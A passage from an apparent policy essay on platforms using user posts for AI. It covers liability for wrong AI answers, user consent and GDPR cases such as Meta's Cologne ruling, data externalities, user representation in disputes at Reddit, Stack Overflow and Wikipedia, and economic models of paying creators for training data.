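Zennyo's main objection is that sellers have less reason to make safe products when the platform pays more of the cost of compensating customers. In the care-spending example, a seller who bears the full cost of harm spends 9 on care, but only 4 if the law moves three quarters of that cost to the platform. In Zennyo's model, the platform itself would choose to bear no liability, because this keeps sellers careful. Forcing the platform to pay can help or hurt customers, and is more likely to help if the platform has little market power.

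Zennyo differs from Hua and Spier partly because they study different decisions. In Zennyo's model, sellers choose how much to invest in safety, while in Hua and Spier's, the platform tries to keep out firms that are already harmful. Zennyo also finds that liability is less likely to benefit customers when sellers can't pay, but that liability encourages the platform to screen out those sellers, which increases the gains.

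Making a platform liable for wrong answers could weaken other parties' financial incentive to prevent them. Anonymous contributors who expect to pay nothing have no such incentive to lose, so this concern applies more to companies that supply AI models. If Reddit had to pay for every wrong answer, Google would have less reason to improve the model behind Reddit Answers. The two companies could restore Google's incentive by contract, provided they can tell whether the model or the retrieved posts caused the mistake.

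Readers may also take less care because, as Lefouili and Madio note, full compensation removes a customer's financial reason for caution. A reader who expects the platform to pay for a flooded kitchen might not click the link that corrects the advice. But courts can reduce awards to careless readers, and few people would risk carbon monoxide poisoning because they might be compensated.

### Evidence from other industries

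The FOSTA episode is good evidence that liability changes what platforms do, but weaker evidence about safety, because fewer sexual posts do not necessarily mean fewer trafficking victims, especially if the activity moves elsewhere.

Most of the studies that Spier and Van Loo review concern physical products. George Priest compared many industries and found no connection between the growth in product liability lawsuits and accident rates. Smaller studies of private aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines also found no clear effect. But regulations changed during the same periods, so these comparisons could have missed a real effect. A later unpublished study by Parker Rogers found that medical devices became safer after regulators loosened their rules and lawsuits increased.

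Evidence on innovation is also mixed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers spent more on research as liability risk rose from low to moderate levels, but less when it was very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that limits on damages for pain and suffering were associated with fewer new medical device patents, perhaps because doctors had less need for devices that protect them from lawsuits. They later found that medical implant makers patented less after lawsuits against them and their suppliers. More patents or research spending do not by themselves make a product safer.

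AI features differ from these products in ways that could change the results. Liability could reduce harm faster because a platform can update an answer tool overnight, whereas a carmaker may have to recall thousands of vehicles. But a wrong AI answer may disappear when the reader closes the page, unlike a broken aircraft part, which investigators can examine in the wreckage. Unless the platform keeps a record, the victim may be unable to prove what the answer said.

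## What users have consented to

Consent rules apply when a platform decides whether it may use a post, before liability rules determine who pays for any harm an AI feature does. Platforms often say that their users agreed, but "agreed" can mean four different things, and someone who agreed in one sense may never have agreed in the others.

### Four kinds of agreement

A copyright licence in the user terms lets a platform copy a contributor's words and pass them on. It covers only what the contributor owns, so a woman who posts about her leaking boiler can license her account of the repair, but she cannot waive her plumber's privacy rights.

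Data protection law covers information about people, no matter who wrote it down. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have one of six legal bases for using such information. Consent is one. Another, legitimate interests, lets a platform use the information without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

A platform can also announce new terms and treat continued use as acceptance. American courts usually expect some notice. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that new terms did not bind a telephone customer when the company had only posted them on its website.

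A platform may treat a user's failure to opt out as agreement. Under the GDPR, silence doesn't count as consent, so a platform that relies on an opt-out in Europe needs another legal basis.

Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. These tests are useful even where the law doesn't apply:

| | Informed? | Specific? | Free? | Revocable? |
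|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence in user terms | Rarely, since few people read them | No, it usually covers almost any use | Only by staying off the platform | Often not |
| Consent under the GDPR | Required | Required | Required | Yes, for future use |
| Acceptance of a changed policy | Only if the user notices the change | Rarely | Refusing can mean losing the account | By leaving, for future use |
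| Failure to opt out | Only if the user knows about the choice | Sometimes | Depends on how easy it is to refuse | Usually, for future use |

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how informed such agreement is by asking 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms that demanded their first-born child as payment. Students joining a fictitious site may be less careful than people who store family photographs on a real one. But in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 American adults, 56% said they often agreed to privacy policies without reading them. Such an agreement can still be a valid contract, so a platform can have users' legal consent to terms they didn't know about.

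### An old post, a post about someone else and a deleted post

Suppose a man wrote on a forum in 2012 about his drinking, stopped logging in three years later, and never heard that the platform sold its archive to an AI company in 2024. Broad licences were already common in 2012, so the one he accepted probably covers the sale. But a licence general enough to cover uses nobody had thought of is too general to pass the test of being specific. He knew that strangers could read the post, but he could hardly have known that a company would use it to train a model that holds conversations.

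He agreed to nothing more in the later steps. He had left the site, so he didn't accept the new policies by continuing to use it, and his not opting out wasn't a choice, because he had never heard of what he could opt out of. If the GDPR applies, the platform would have to rely on legitimate interests, because it can't ask for his consent without finding him first.

The plumber in the boiler thread is in a weaker position. He may have no account, in which case he has accepted no terms and has no settings to change. The GDPR still gives him rights over the information, including a right to object and in some cases a right to have it erased. But he can't use these rights until he discovers the post.

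Deleting a post is the clearest way to withdraw agreement. But the copyright licence users grant Reddit is irrevocable, and Reddit could change its policy that licensees must honour deletions. Even under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so it wouldn't affect a model that a company has already trained.

### How four platforms handle objections

By late 2025, Reddit, Meta, X and LinkedIn all used public posts for AI unless the contributor took some action:

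| Platform | Material it uses | Default | How to object | Past material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Public posts and comments, for its own AI features and for licensees | Used | No general opt-out; contributors can delete posts | Included; deletion limits later use |
| Meta, in the EU | Adults' public posts, photographs and comments, and their exchanges with Meta's AI | Used | An online form | Included unless the person objects before training |
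| X | Public posts and exchanges with Grok | Used | A privacy setting | Included; the setting limits later training |
| LinkedIn | Profile details and public posts, but not private messages | Used | A setting for generative AI | Included; refusal doesn't undo earlier training |

Meta's objection form, quoted in Pesch (2025), *AI hot mess*, promises not to train on private messages between friends and family unless somebody in the chat shares them with Meta's AI. Users could easily miss this exception, which means one member of a group can expose what the others wrote. For example, someone who asks the AI to transcribe a friend's voice message may be sharing the friend's words without asking her.

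Pesch, though a critic of Meta, credits it with giving users more control than its rivals did, because it announced its plans and let users object. Many X users learned that their posts were training Grok from another user's viral post. LinkedIn reportedly began training before it updated its privacy policy. It began training on Europeans' data in November 2025, and the Dutch data protection regulator warned that the material could go back to 2003. A regulator can sometimes do more about past posts than a setting can. After the Irish regulator took X to court in August 2024, X agreed not to train Grok on posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August that year.

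Opt-out rules give platforms a financial reason to make objecting inconvenient. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, and each user's posts are worth $1 for training. If 20% would refuse when asked clearly, but only 2% would do so through a form buried in the settings, burying the form is worth $18 million. Pesch writes that Meta hid its opt-out option so well in 2024 that media outlets and content creators published instructions for finding it.

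### Meta's training and the Cologne ruling

Meta planned to start training on Europeans' posts on 26 June 2024 but postponed because of objections. The Irish regulator then asked the EU's joint board of data protection authorities for an opinion, according to a later court judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation. Meta announced a new plan in April 2025, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later.

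The court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that found the decision convincing, reports that the judges applied the usual three-part test:

1. The company must have a legitimate interest. Meta's was commercial, namely developing and marketing a conversational AI product, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm.
2. Using the data must be necessary. The court accepted that training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full.
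3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. The court considered what Meta had told users, their right to object, and its measures to protect them.

According to Mondaq, those measures covered details such as addresses and number plates. The court also noted that Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and given users time to object. It ruled for Meta even though it understood that the posts could include sensitive information and data about children. Mondaq considers that conclusion open to criticism.

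The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive information such as health or religion, with an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves. The court applied this exception to public posts because an average user must know that anyone can see them, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. That reasoning fits someone who writes openly about his own drinking, but not someone whose brother writes about it.

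The judges assumed that the ban on using sensitive data would apply to people mentioned in other people's posts only once those people asked for removal. heise online reports that the judges were not entirely sure about this. Their doubts seem justified, because the rule requires the person who knows least about a post to act first.

Pesch objects mostly to how the court handled evidence. She writes that it relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and gave too much weight to a one-page press release from the Irish regulator. The regulator had issued the release the night before the hearing, and it cited no provision of the GDPR. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them on the losing side. They told her that the Hamburg regulator said in court that he would try to stop Meta. He dropped this plan after the judgment, saying he wanted a consistent European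 approach.

Her point about the objection form matters most to users. The Irish regulator had required Meta to improve the form, so people who used an earlier version may have objected without success. But the manager's statement, as the judgment summarises it, covered only the form in use at the time, so the court had little chance to find out whether earlier objections had worked.

The balancing test gives a platform an incentive to add safeguards, which an ordinary consent box does not. If a court counts the removal of addresses in the platform's favour, the platform has a reason to remove them. The incentive is weak if the court accepts the platform's own description of its safeguards.

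The ruling was also only preliminary. PwC's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* explains that the court had no time to consult the EU's Court of Justice and that a full trial could end differently. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application without examining the question, because the matter was not urgent enough. Meanwhile Meta was training its models, which the consumer organisation had wanted to prevent. The organisation had asked for a fast decision because training is hard to undo, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

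### A new clause for AI in the GDPR

The EU may write the Cologne court's approach into law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new article on AI as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. A paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes the original version of the article as helping to clarify when companies can rely on legitimate interests. That version would have included an unconditional right to object.

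Member states opposed the new article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe (2026), although the EU's two data protection bodies had accepted the idea if it came with safeguards. A draft leaked from the Irish presidency of the Council revived the article in September, the privacy group noyb reported in *AI* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026).

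According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's version allows companies to develop and operate AI using personal data on the basis of legitimate interests. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, provide safeguards and respect the right to object. Sensitive data could appear in training material only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

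noyb reads the clause very differently. In its second statement, *AI* (noyb, 2026), it says that AI companies would automatically have an overriding interest, including over people who have never been their customers. It also points out that the promised safeguards already apply under existing law. This second criticism is stronger than the first. Cornelißen's reading, in which the balancing test survives, fits the reference to legitimate interests better. But the ordinary GDPR right to object is weaker than the unconditional one the Commission proposed, because a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

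Supporters want the clause because regulators have left companies unsure what the law allows. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) says the AI provisions are needed to settle questions that the board of regulators deliberately left open. A legal opinion for Germany's consumer federation, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband's *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, objects that the approach reverses the law's protective logic and weakens the requirement that data use be necessary. Both could be right, since the clause could make the law clearer while giving people little protection.

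Another part of the Council's position, a proposed article on pseudonyms, could matter more to Reddit's licensees. Data without a person's name would not count as personal data for a buyer who cannot identify the person. A licensee that received posts without usernames might therefore argue that much of the archive falls outside the GDPR. That argument would fail for the boiler thread, which names the plumber, and would be risky for a long account of a divorce, because the details could identify the couple.

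The Council's position is not yet law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament is due to agree its own position in February 2027. The institutions must then negotiate a final text. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb says the AI clause had German support. Both can be true, because Germany had proposed looser rules for AI and reportedly objected over cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. Until the law changes, training on Europeans' posts depends on the existing GDPR and the same disputed reading of legitimate interests.

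### Quiet changes to terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned AI companies about quietly loosening their privacy promises. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that a company might break the law if it started using customers' data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The FTC cited its case two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold Hooked on Phonics reading lessons. Without notifying customers or getting their consent, the company had changed its privacy policy so that it could share their information.

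The warning helps most where a company made a clear promise. If a platform told users in 2012 that it would never share their posts with other companies, selling those posts in 2024 under a new policy would be an obvious problem. If the 2012 terms allowed almost anything, the FTC would have a harder case because the platform could say that it broke no promise, which gives an advantage to companies that reserved broad rights early.

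VentureBeat criticised the FTC's warning as late, noting that Google had already updated its policy in July 2023. Jia and colleagues list Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta among the companies that have been changing their terms despite the agency's position. The FTC does not appear to have brought a major case against any of them for doing so. In a related case in 2021, however, it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures, after accusing the company of misleading those users. An order like that would change a platform's incentives far more than a requirement to send a clearer email.

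### When everyone agrees and the result is still bad

Even well-informed consent has a problem when one person's data reveals something about another. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this data externality. In the model, a platform pays users, with money or a free service, for data that it uses to predict a trait of each user, such as what she is likely to buy. The paper measures "leaked information" by how much the data reduces the average squared error of these predictions.

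The lowest price a user will accept is

p = v(I₁ − I₀)

where v is the value she places on each unit of privacy, I₁ is the information that leaks if she shares her data, and I₀ is what leaks if she doesn't. The second quantity depends on what other people share. The more they have already revealed about her, the less she gives up by selling, and the lower the price.

Suppose two users would each lose 10 if the platform knew everything about them, and each user's data reveals enough about the other to make her lose 8. If the first user sells her data, the second loses 8 whatever she does. Selling her own data adds only 2 to that loss, so she accepts a price of 2. The first user reasons in the same way. If knowing everything about both users is worth 12 to the platform, it pays 4 and keeps 8. The users lose 20 and receive 4, so they are 16 worse off, and the users and the platform together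 are 8 worse off.

Both users understood the deal and freely accepted it, so better information or an opt-in rule would not necessarily prevent the loss. Each user values their privacy at 10, but most of it is already gone by the time they decide, so the low prices don't mean that they care little about it.

In this example, both users could refuse to sell if they trusted each other. At a price of 2, a user who expects the other to refuse should refuse too, because selling would cost her the full 10, so both refusing is also an equilibrium. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever equilibrium is most profitable for it. Without this assumption, it would have to offer one user 10 and the other 2, which would use up its entire gain.

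The problem is harder to avoid when users value privacy differently. In the paper's example, the platform gains 1 from knowing each of two users, and the first values her privacy at one half, so she will sell her data even if the second doesn't. If the two are very similar, her data reveals almost everything about the second, who then sells for close to nothing because refusing would no longer protect her. If the second user values her privacy at 5, the platform gains 2 but the users lose 5.5 between them. Similarly, a man who enjoys discussing his family's gambling problems online can leave his brother with little privacy left to protect.

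Sharing would be efficient if the second user valued her privacy at less than 1, although the platform would still get most of the benefit. Identical users who value privacy very highly can also keep their data private. If each of the two users in the earlier illustration stood to lose 40 instead of 10, with the same proportion already revealed, each would want 8, and the platform would not pay a total of 16 for data worth 12. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't fix the low prices and can make people worse off.

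In the paper's model, a tax on each data sale, set separately for every person, could produce the best result, but the paper acknowledges that nobody could calculate such taxes in practice. A uniform tax might help under some conditions. The paper's main proposal is an intermediary between users and the platform that would "decorrelate" each person's data, which means removing what it reveals about others.

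Suppose two brothers' interests in gambling each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The intermediary gives the platform the first brother's data minus 0.8 times the second's. The result still carries information about the first brother but is uncorrelated with the second brother's interest. In the earlier illustration, each user would ask for 10 if neither user's data revealed anything about the other. The platform would then have to pay 20, so the harmful sale wouldn't happen.

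Decorrelation is much harder with forum posts. An intermediary can subtract one number from another, but it can't remove the plumber from a complaint about his work without destroying the complaint. The intermediary also needs everyone's data to do the calculation, so people would have to trust it. The model assumes normally distributed traits and a platform that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. It also assumes the platform wants to predict individuals, which fits advertising better than training a general text model. The closest case among AI features is retrieval, where one person's post can directly expose another person.

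Protections that don't depend on the contributor's choice would be more practical. For example, a platform could keep private individuals' names out of its AI answers by default and let people without an account report posts about themselves. These measures wouldn't give the plumber a say in training, but both would reduce the harm the woman's agreement could cause him.

### What people want and what they do

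noyb, which campaigns against Meta's use of user data for AI training, commissioned a 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% said they wanted the company to use their data this way. Others may tolerate it without actively wanting it, but the figure makes it hard to treat most users' silence as support.

Actual opt-out rates tend to be low. In England, roughly 5% of patients have opted out of having their confidential health records used for research and planning. That system covers tens of millions of people and information far more sensitive than most posts, but patients may trust the health service more than they trust Meta. Meta's figures would be better evidence, but the company does not appear to have published how many Europeans objected.

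We can't tell from a low opt-out rate whether users approve of a setting or just left the default in place. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested how defaults affect organ donation choices in an online experiment with 161 people. When participants had to opt in, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% who remained donors when they had to opt out. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate, which was close to the opt-out result.

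In that experiment, an opt-out default for organ donation matched most people's active choice, but the German survey suggests that an opt-out default for AI training does not. A better study, which Meta could run quickly, would randomly assign real users to an opt-in, an opt-out or a compulsory choice, and tell them beforehand that refusing later won't remove their posts from a finished model.

### The case for opt-out

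The best argument for an opt-out rule is that data can benefit many people besides the person who supplies it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that most economic research on data emphasizes these benefits and the risk of too little sharing. Someone who posts a careful account of fixing a boiler might help thousands of strangers through an AI answer. She gets nothing for agreeing, so she may ignore a request for consent even if she has no objection, and an opt-in rule would then exclude her post.

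Opt-in rules can also skew the training data. Suppose a fifth of a platform's users write in a minority language, and 2% of them opt in, compared with 10% of everyone else. Their share of the data falls from 20% to less than 5%. Under an opt-out rule, if 10% of them and 5% of everyone else opted out, their share would still be about 19%. Meta made a version of this argument in 2024, when it said that training on Europeans' posts would help its AI reflect their languages, cultures and history. The argument is plausible for a small language with few other sources of text, but much weaker for English or German, which have many.

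Representative data also matters to safety, because a model that has seen few posts by people with a rare illness may give them worse advice. But a collection of public posts is never fully representative, because most visitors to a forum don't write anything. Platforms could also ask for consent more actively among underrepresented groups, instead of using gaps in the data as a reason not to ask anyone.

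Platforms can reasonably argue that getting consent for old posts is too difficult, but this argument is weak for current users. A platform may be unable to reach someone who left in 2015, and asking everyone mentioned in a post would be impossible. But it can ask current users on a single screen when they next log in, as platforms already do when they want a phone number. Meta had already contacted its users about the change, so it could have added a clear yes-or-no choice with little extra effort, though it would have lost the data of users who declined.

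An opt-out rule is easiest to defend for ordinary public posts, when people hear about it before training starts and can refuse in one step. It is hard to defend for a photograph of someone's child or an account of a brother's addiction, because the people with the most to lose often didn't write the post and may never see the opt-out form.

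## Who speaks for users, and whether paying them helps

Representation means having some power to change a decision, either directly or through someone who acts for you. It differs from consent, which lets people accept or refuse terms the platform has already written, and from compensation, which pays them for the results of someone else's decision. Suppose Reddit asks the woman with the leaking boiler whether it may license her post, and pays her $5 when she agrees. She has consented and been paid, but she still has no say in whether the answer tool names her plumber or leaves out the reply that corrects her.

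In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more to people who could leave, but if the most demanding members leave first, the organisation loses its best critics.

### Leaving a forum

A forum is hard to leave because its value depends on who else is there. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and each gets a benefit of 1 for every 100 people on it, or 10 in total. A rival site would be 20% better at the same size. If everyone moved, each member would get 12, but a member who moved alone would get almost nothing. A member would gain by moving only after about 45% of the others had left.

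Sarah Gilbert, who moderates a history forum on Reddit and studies online communities at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* that many people feel helpless about AI training because "there's nowhere to go" except offline.

Leaving a platform also withdraws only a contributor's future posts, because the old ones usually stay in the archive, and it can hurt people who had no part in the dispute. The software developer Jeff Johnson decided to quit Reddit when it announced the end of its RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts in a separate app. In *Reddit to Remove RSS*, Tsai (2026) quotes him as saying that his biggest regret was having to close the subreddit where he helped his customers.

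The best measurement of users leaving a platform comes from 2023, when Reddit began charging for its API, which forced Apollo and several other independent apps to shut down. In *Reddit Rehab*, Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) followed 9,125 people who had posted in subreddits about six of these apps. The average number active each day fell by 22%, from 3,263 in the spring to 2,548 in the autumn, and their comments fell by 16%. On the day before the shutdown, 331 of them commented for the last time, compared with about six on an ordinary day. About 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so.

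The study attributes the whole 22% to the shutdown, which is probably too much. Ordinary departures, at six a day, would come to about 12% of the sample over the half year between the two periods. But the sample also includes people who posted in these subreddits after the shutdown and so hadn't left, which makes the loss look smaller.

Reddit as a whole changed little. The researchers found no clear effect on comments in the ten large subreddits that these people used most. They suggest that most people found it easier to switch to Reddit's own app, which had the same conversations, than to move to another site. A platform that tracks only total activity could therefore miss the loss of the one heating engineer who kept a small repair forum accurate.

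### The Reddit blackout

Moderators also protested against Reddit's new charges for apps. Apollo's developer had calculated that the charges would cost him about $20 million a year. On 12 June 2023, moderators made thousands of subreddits private, so that most people could no longer read them. They wanted Reddit to lower the charges enough for the apps to survive, Fortune (2023) reported, and many were worried about losing moderation tools and apps that blind people relied on.

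Morris (2023) reported that more than 6,000 subreddits were still closed two days later, and that Huffman had told staff in a leaked memo that he had seen no significant effect on revenue. The protesters had originally planned to stop after 48 hours, so Reddit could wait. Even losing all revenue for two days would have cost Reddit about $4.4 million of the $804 million it earned that year.

Huffman said Reddit would not let the closed subreddits stay offline indefinitely, even if it had to find new moderators, and Reddit later replaced some of the protesting moderators. Reddit kept the charges but exempted moderation tools and non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. The exemption for these apps helped blind users, but most protesters didn't get what they wanted.

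It is also unclear whom the moderators represented. Readers hadn't elected them, and the blackout shut many readers out. Waltenberger and colleagues suggest that moderators stirred up more discontent than the changes did, but their data are mainly activity counts, which can't show why people were angry.

In 2024 Reddit took away the protesters' main tactic. Knobloch reports in *Reaction to protests* that moderators now need staff approval to make a public subreddit private or label it as adult, although Reddit automatically approves requests from very small or new communities. Reddit's head of community, Laura Nestler, discussed the rule with moderators before announcing it. They told her that people would see it as punishment, but Reddit introduced it anyway. This consultation doesn't count as representation, because the moderators had no power to change the decision.

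The dispute over outside apps resumed in September 2026, when Reddit said it would end RSS feeds that November and public API access in March 2027. It blamed scraping and automated abuse. Moderators objected, but *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports no change of plan. Reddit offered moderators another way to receive alerts and told everyone else there was "no replacement". It also set up a $1 million fund that pays $1,000 to each eligible app that moves to Reddit's developer platform. The fund can cover 1,000 apps, but more than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move.

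Reddit is also making Rules Hub, its AI moderation tool, a default way to enforce rules. If AI does more of the moderating, Reddit will depend less on volunteers, and a moderators' strike will put less pressure on the company.

### Stack Overflow's deleted answers

In May 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Stack Overflow, which then had more than 59 million questions and answers. According to Bilic Arar's *Do not delete*, OpenAI could use these posts to improve its models and promised to credit the Stack Overflow community in ChatGPT. Some contributors objected that nobody had asked them, and tried to delete their answers or replace them with protest messages.

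In a comment quoted by ITPro, one Stack Overflow user wrote that moderators had restored their deleted answers within an hour and suspended their account for seven days. According to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024), the moderators said that posts belong to a collective work and contributors can delete them only in exceptional cases. The site's terms also gave it an irrevocable licence to the posts, and its partnership with OpenAI went ahead.

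Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told the Associated Press that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. But most of those users only read, so it would be better to compare the protesters with the people who write answers. A few hundred experts could supply a large share of the good answers in a specialised subject.

Stack Overflow had a good reason to restore the answers, since deleting a correct one hurts programmers who rely on it. It could have kept them online for readers but left them out of the material it gave to OpenAI. This would have been only a partial remedy, because the answers carry a Creative Commons licence and anyone can copy them from the site.

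### Where users have won

Wikipedia's editors have had more success. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, planned a two-week trial that would show mobile readers AI-generated summaries at the top of articles. It paused the experiment after an overwhelmingly negative reaction from editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. One editor warned that the summaries would do immediate and irreversible harm to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation.

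Unlike Reddit, the foundation sells no advertising and has no shareholders, so it lost little by waiting. Wikipedia's licence also lets editors copy the whole encyclopedia to a new site, which makes a threat to leave much more credible. Many contributors to the Spanish edition left this way in 2002, mainly because they feared Wikipedia would start carrying advertising.

A pause is weaker than a permanent veto, though, and editors don't necessarily speak for readers, some of whom might have liked a short summary. A platform can also grant only part of a demand. After moderators complained about dangerous medical advice, Reddit stopped showing AI answers about sensitive topics beside posts, but it didn't let moderators turn the feature off.

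### Regulators, lawsuits and other substitutes

When users have little direct voice, other institutions can sometimes act for them:

| Substitute | Whom it represents | What it can compel | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Everyone the law protects, including people without accounts | Bans, changes and fines | Brazil stopped Meta's AI training for about two months in 2024 |
| Class action | People with the same legal claim | Damages, and sometimes changes | $725 million from Meta over Cambridge Analytica |
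| User council | Selected users | Usually nothing | Mostly advice |
| Data union | Its members | Better terms, if members can withhold their data | Little so far for people who post on forums |
| Data trust | People who put their data into it | Limits on the data it controls | Mostly proposals |

Regulators have the most power. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority banned Meta from training AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais ($8,820) for each day it disobeyed. Meta could easily afford that, about $3.2 million a year, but it suspended some of its AI features in Brazil anyway. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier for them to object. Brazilians still got no say over how Meta's AI would work. A regulator can also protect the plumber, who has no account, but it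 can only enforce rights the law already gives him.

A class action lets many people with the same claim sue together. Jia and colleagues cite two large privacy settlements by Meta: $725 million over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained Facebook users' data, and $1.4 billion over the misuse of biometric data in Texas. Only the first was a class action; the state of Texas brought the second case and received the money. About 250 million Facebook users were eligible for a share of the first settlement, which works out to less than $3 each before legal fees. Those who filed claims received more because most eligible users didn't file.

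Book authors have done better than users. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated copies it had downloaded. But the settlement covered only books with registered copyrights, and almost nobody registers the copyright in an online comment.

User councils and votes seldom bind a platform. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on some policy changes, and promised to follow the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% opposed changes that would abolish the voting system. A binding result needed roughly 300 million votes, so Facebook made the changes. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content, can order the company to restore or remove a particular post. But users don't elect its members, and Meta can reject its advice on policy.

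A data union bargains over its members' data as a trade union bargains over pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say these unions are still at an early stage. In their most successful example, an ordinary trade union won journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* a 25% share of licensing revenue. Those journalists can strike, and French law already entitles them to part of some licensing income. Forum contributors have neither advantage. They own their posts and could license them through a union, but Reddit could still sell the same posts to the same buyers.

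Contributors could still refuse to write new posts. But if a union represented 20% of the people who answer boiler questions, licensees would probably make do with answers from the other 80%.

In a data trust, a trustee controls people's data and has a legal duty to act in their interests. Jia and colleagues also mention MIDATA, a health data cooperative whose members pool their records and negotiate together. This works better for medical records, which outsiders can't easily copy, than for public posts that Reddit already holds. Unions and trusts leave out the plumber unless he joins one and it has some control over what other people post about him.

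### What pay changes for creators

Platforms could pay contributors instead of giving them power. Luo and colleagues found in November 2026 that payment can increase creators' income while AI takes over their sales. Their model is the one used earlier for stock-image marketplaces, in which photographers compete with an AI trained on their work and take their training data with them if they leave.

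Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 customers and two photographers. This example uses the model's formulas and one of its sets of parameters, with money scaled to dollars. A picture that exactly matches a customer's taste is worth $7 to that customer if the stronger photographer took it and $4 if the weaker one did. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line between the two photographers' styles, and a picture loses up to $10 in value the further its style is from the customer's taste. An AI image is worth $5.50 to everyone, because the AI has learned from both photographers and can match any taste. Photographers receive 30% of the revenue from their own sales.

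Without pay for training data, the platform charges $5.50 for an AI image, which is all that it is worth to a customer. It must then decide how much to charge for photographs. At a price of p dollars, the weaker photographer sells 100(4 − p) pictures and receives

30p(4 − p)

She needs to earn about $52 to cover the cost of staying on the site. The platform therefore charges $3.51, the highest price at which she can earn that much. She sells 49 photographs and just breaks even.

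The platform protects her sales because losing her data would cut its profit from $4,289 to at most $858.

If the platform must pay photographers 30% of its AI revenue, split equally, and let them opt out of training, the weaker photographer earns $763 from AI sales alone, so she would stay even if she sold no photographs. The platform no longer has to protect her sales, and it raises the price of photographs to $6.25 so that more customers choose AI images. She then sells no photographs, because customers value hers at $4 at most.

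| | Without pay for data | With pay for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI image | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI images sold | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's gain, after costs | $0 | $712 |
| Stronger photographer's gain, after costs | $277 | $814 |
| Customers' gain | $621 | $28 |
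| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Total gain | $5,187 | $5,443 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases. The total rises by 5% because more customers get an image that suits their taste exactly. These customers don't benefit, because the platform charges them the full value of that image. The remaining buyers of photographs pay much more.

The platform earns $400 less when it pays for data, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it. If staying on the site cost photographers twice as much, the platform would have to cut the price of photographs further to keep the weaker photographer. Its profit without paying for data would fall to $3,534, and it would then choose to pay.

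Better AI increases the difference between paying photographers and not paying them. If the AI images became worth $1.50 more to everyone, they would take the whole market if photographers were paid, but both photographers would keep their existing sales if they weren't. The rule for dividing the money also matters. If the platform divided it by each photographer's contribution to the AI's quality, $208 would move from the weaker photographer to the stronger one. A photographer whose data adds very little may then no longer earn enough to stay.

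### Why unpaid forums may differ

Luo and colleagues name Reddit and Meta as platforms that make AI training a condition of taking part, but the rest of the model fits forums less well. People who post on Reddit don't sell anything, so Reddit has no sales to protect. The closest equivalent is the attention a post attracts in replies and votes. Reddit is also free to read, so it can't steer people towards AI answers by raising the price of reading posts, but it could make the answers more prominent.

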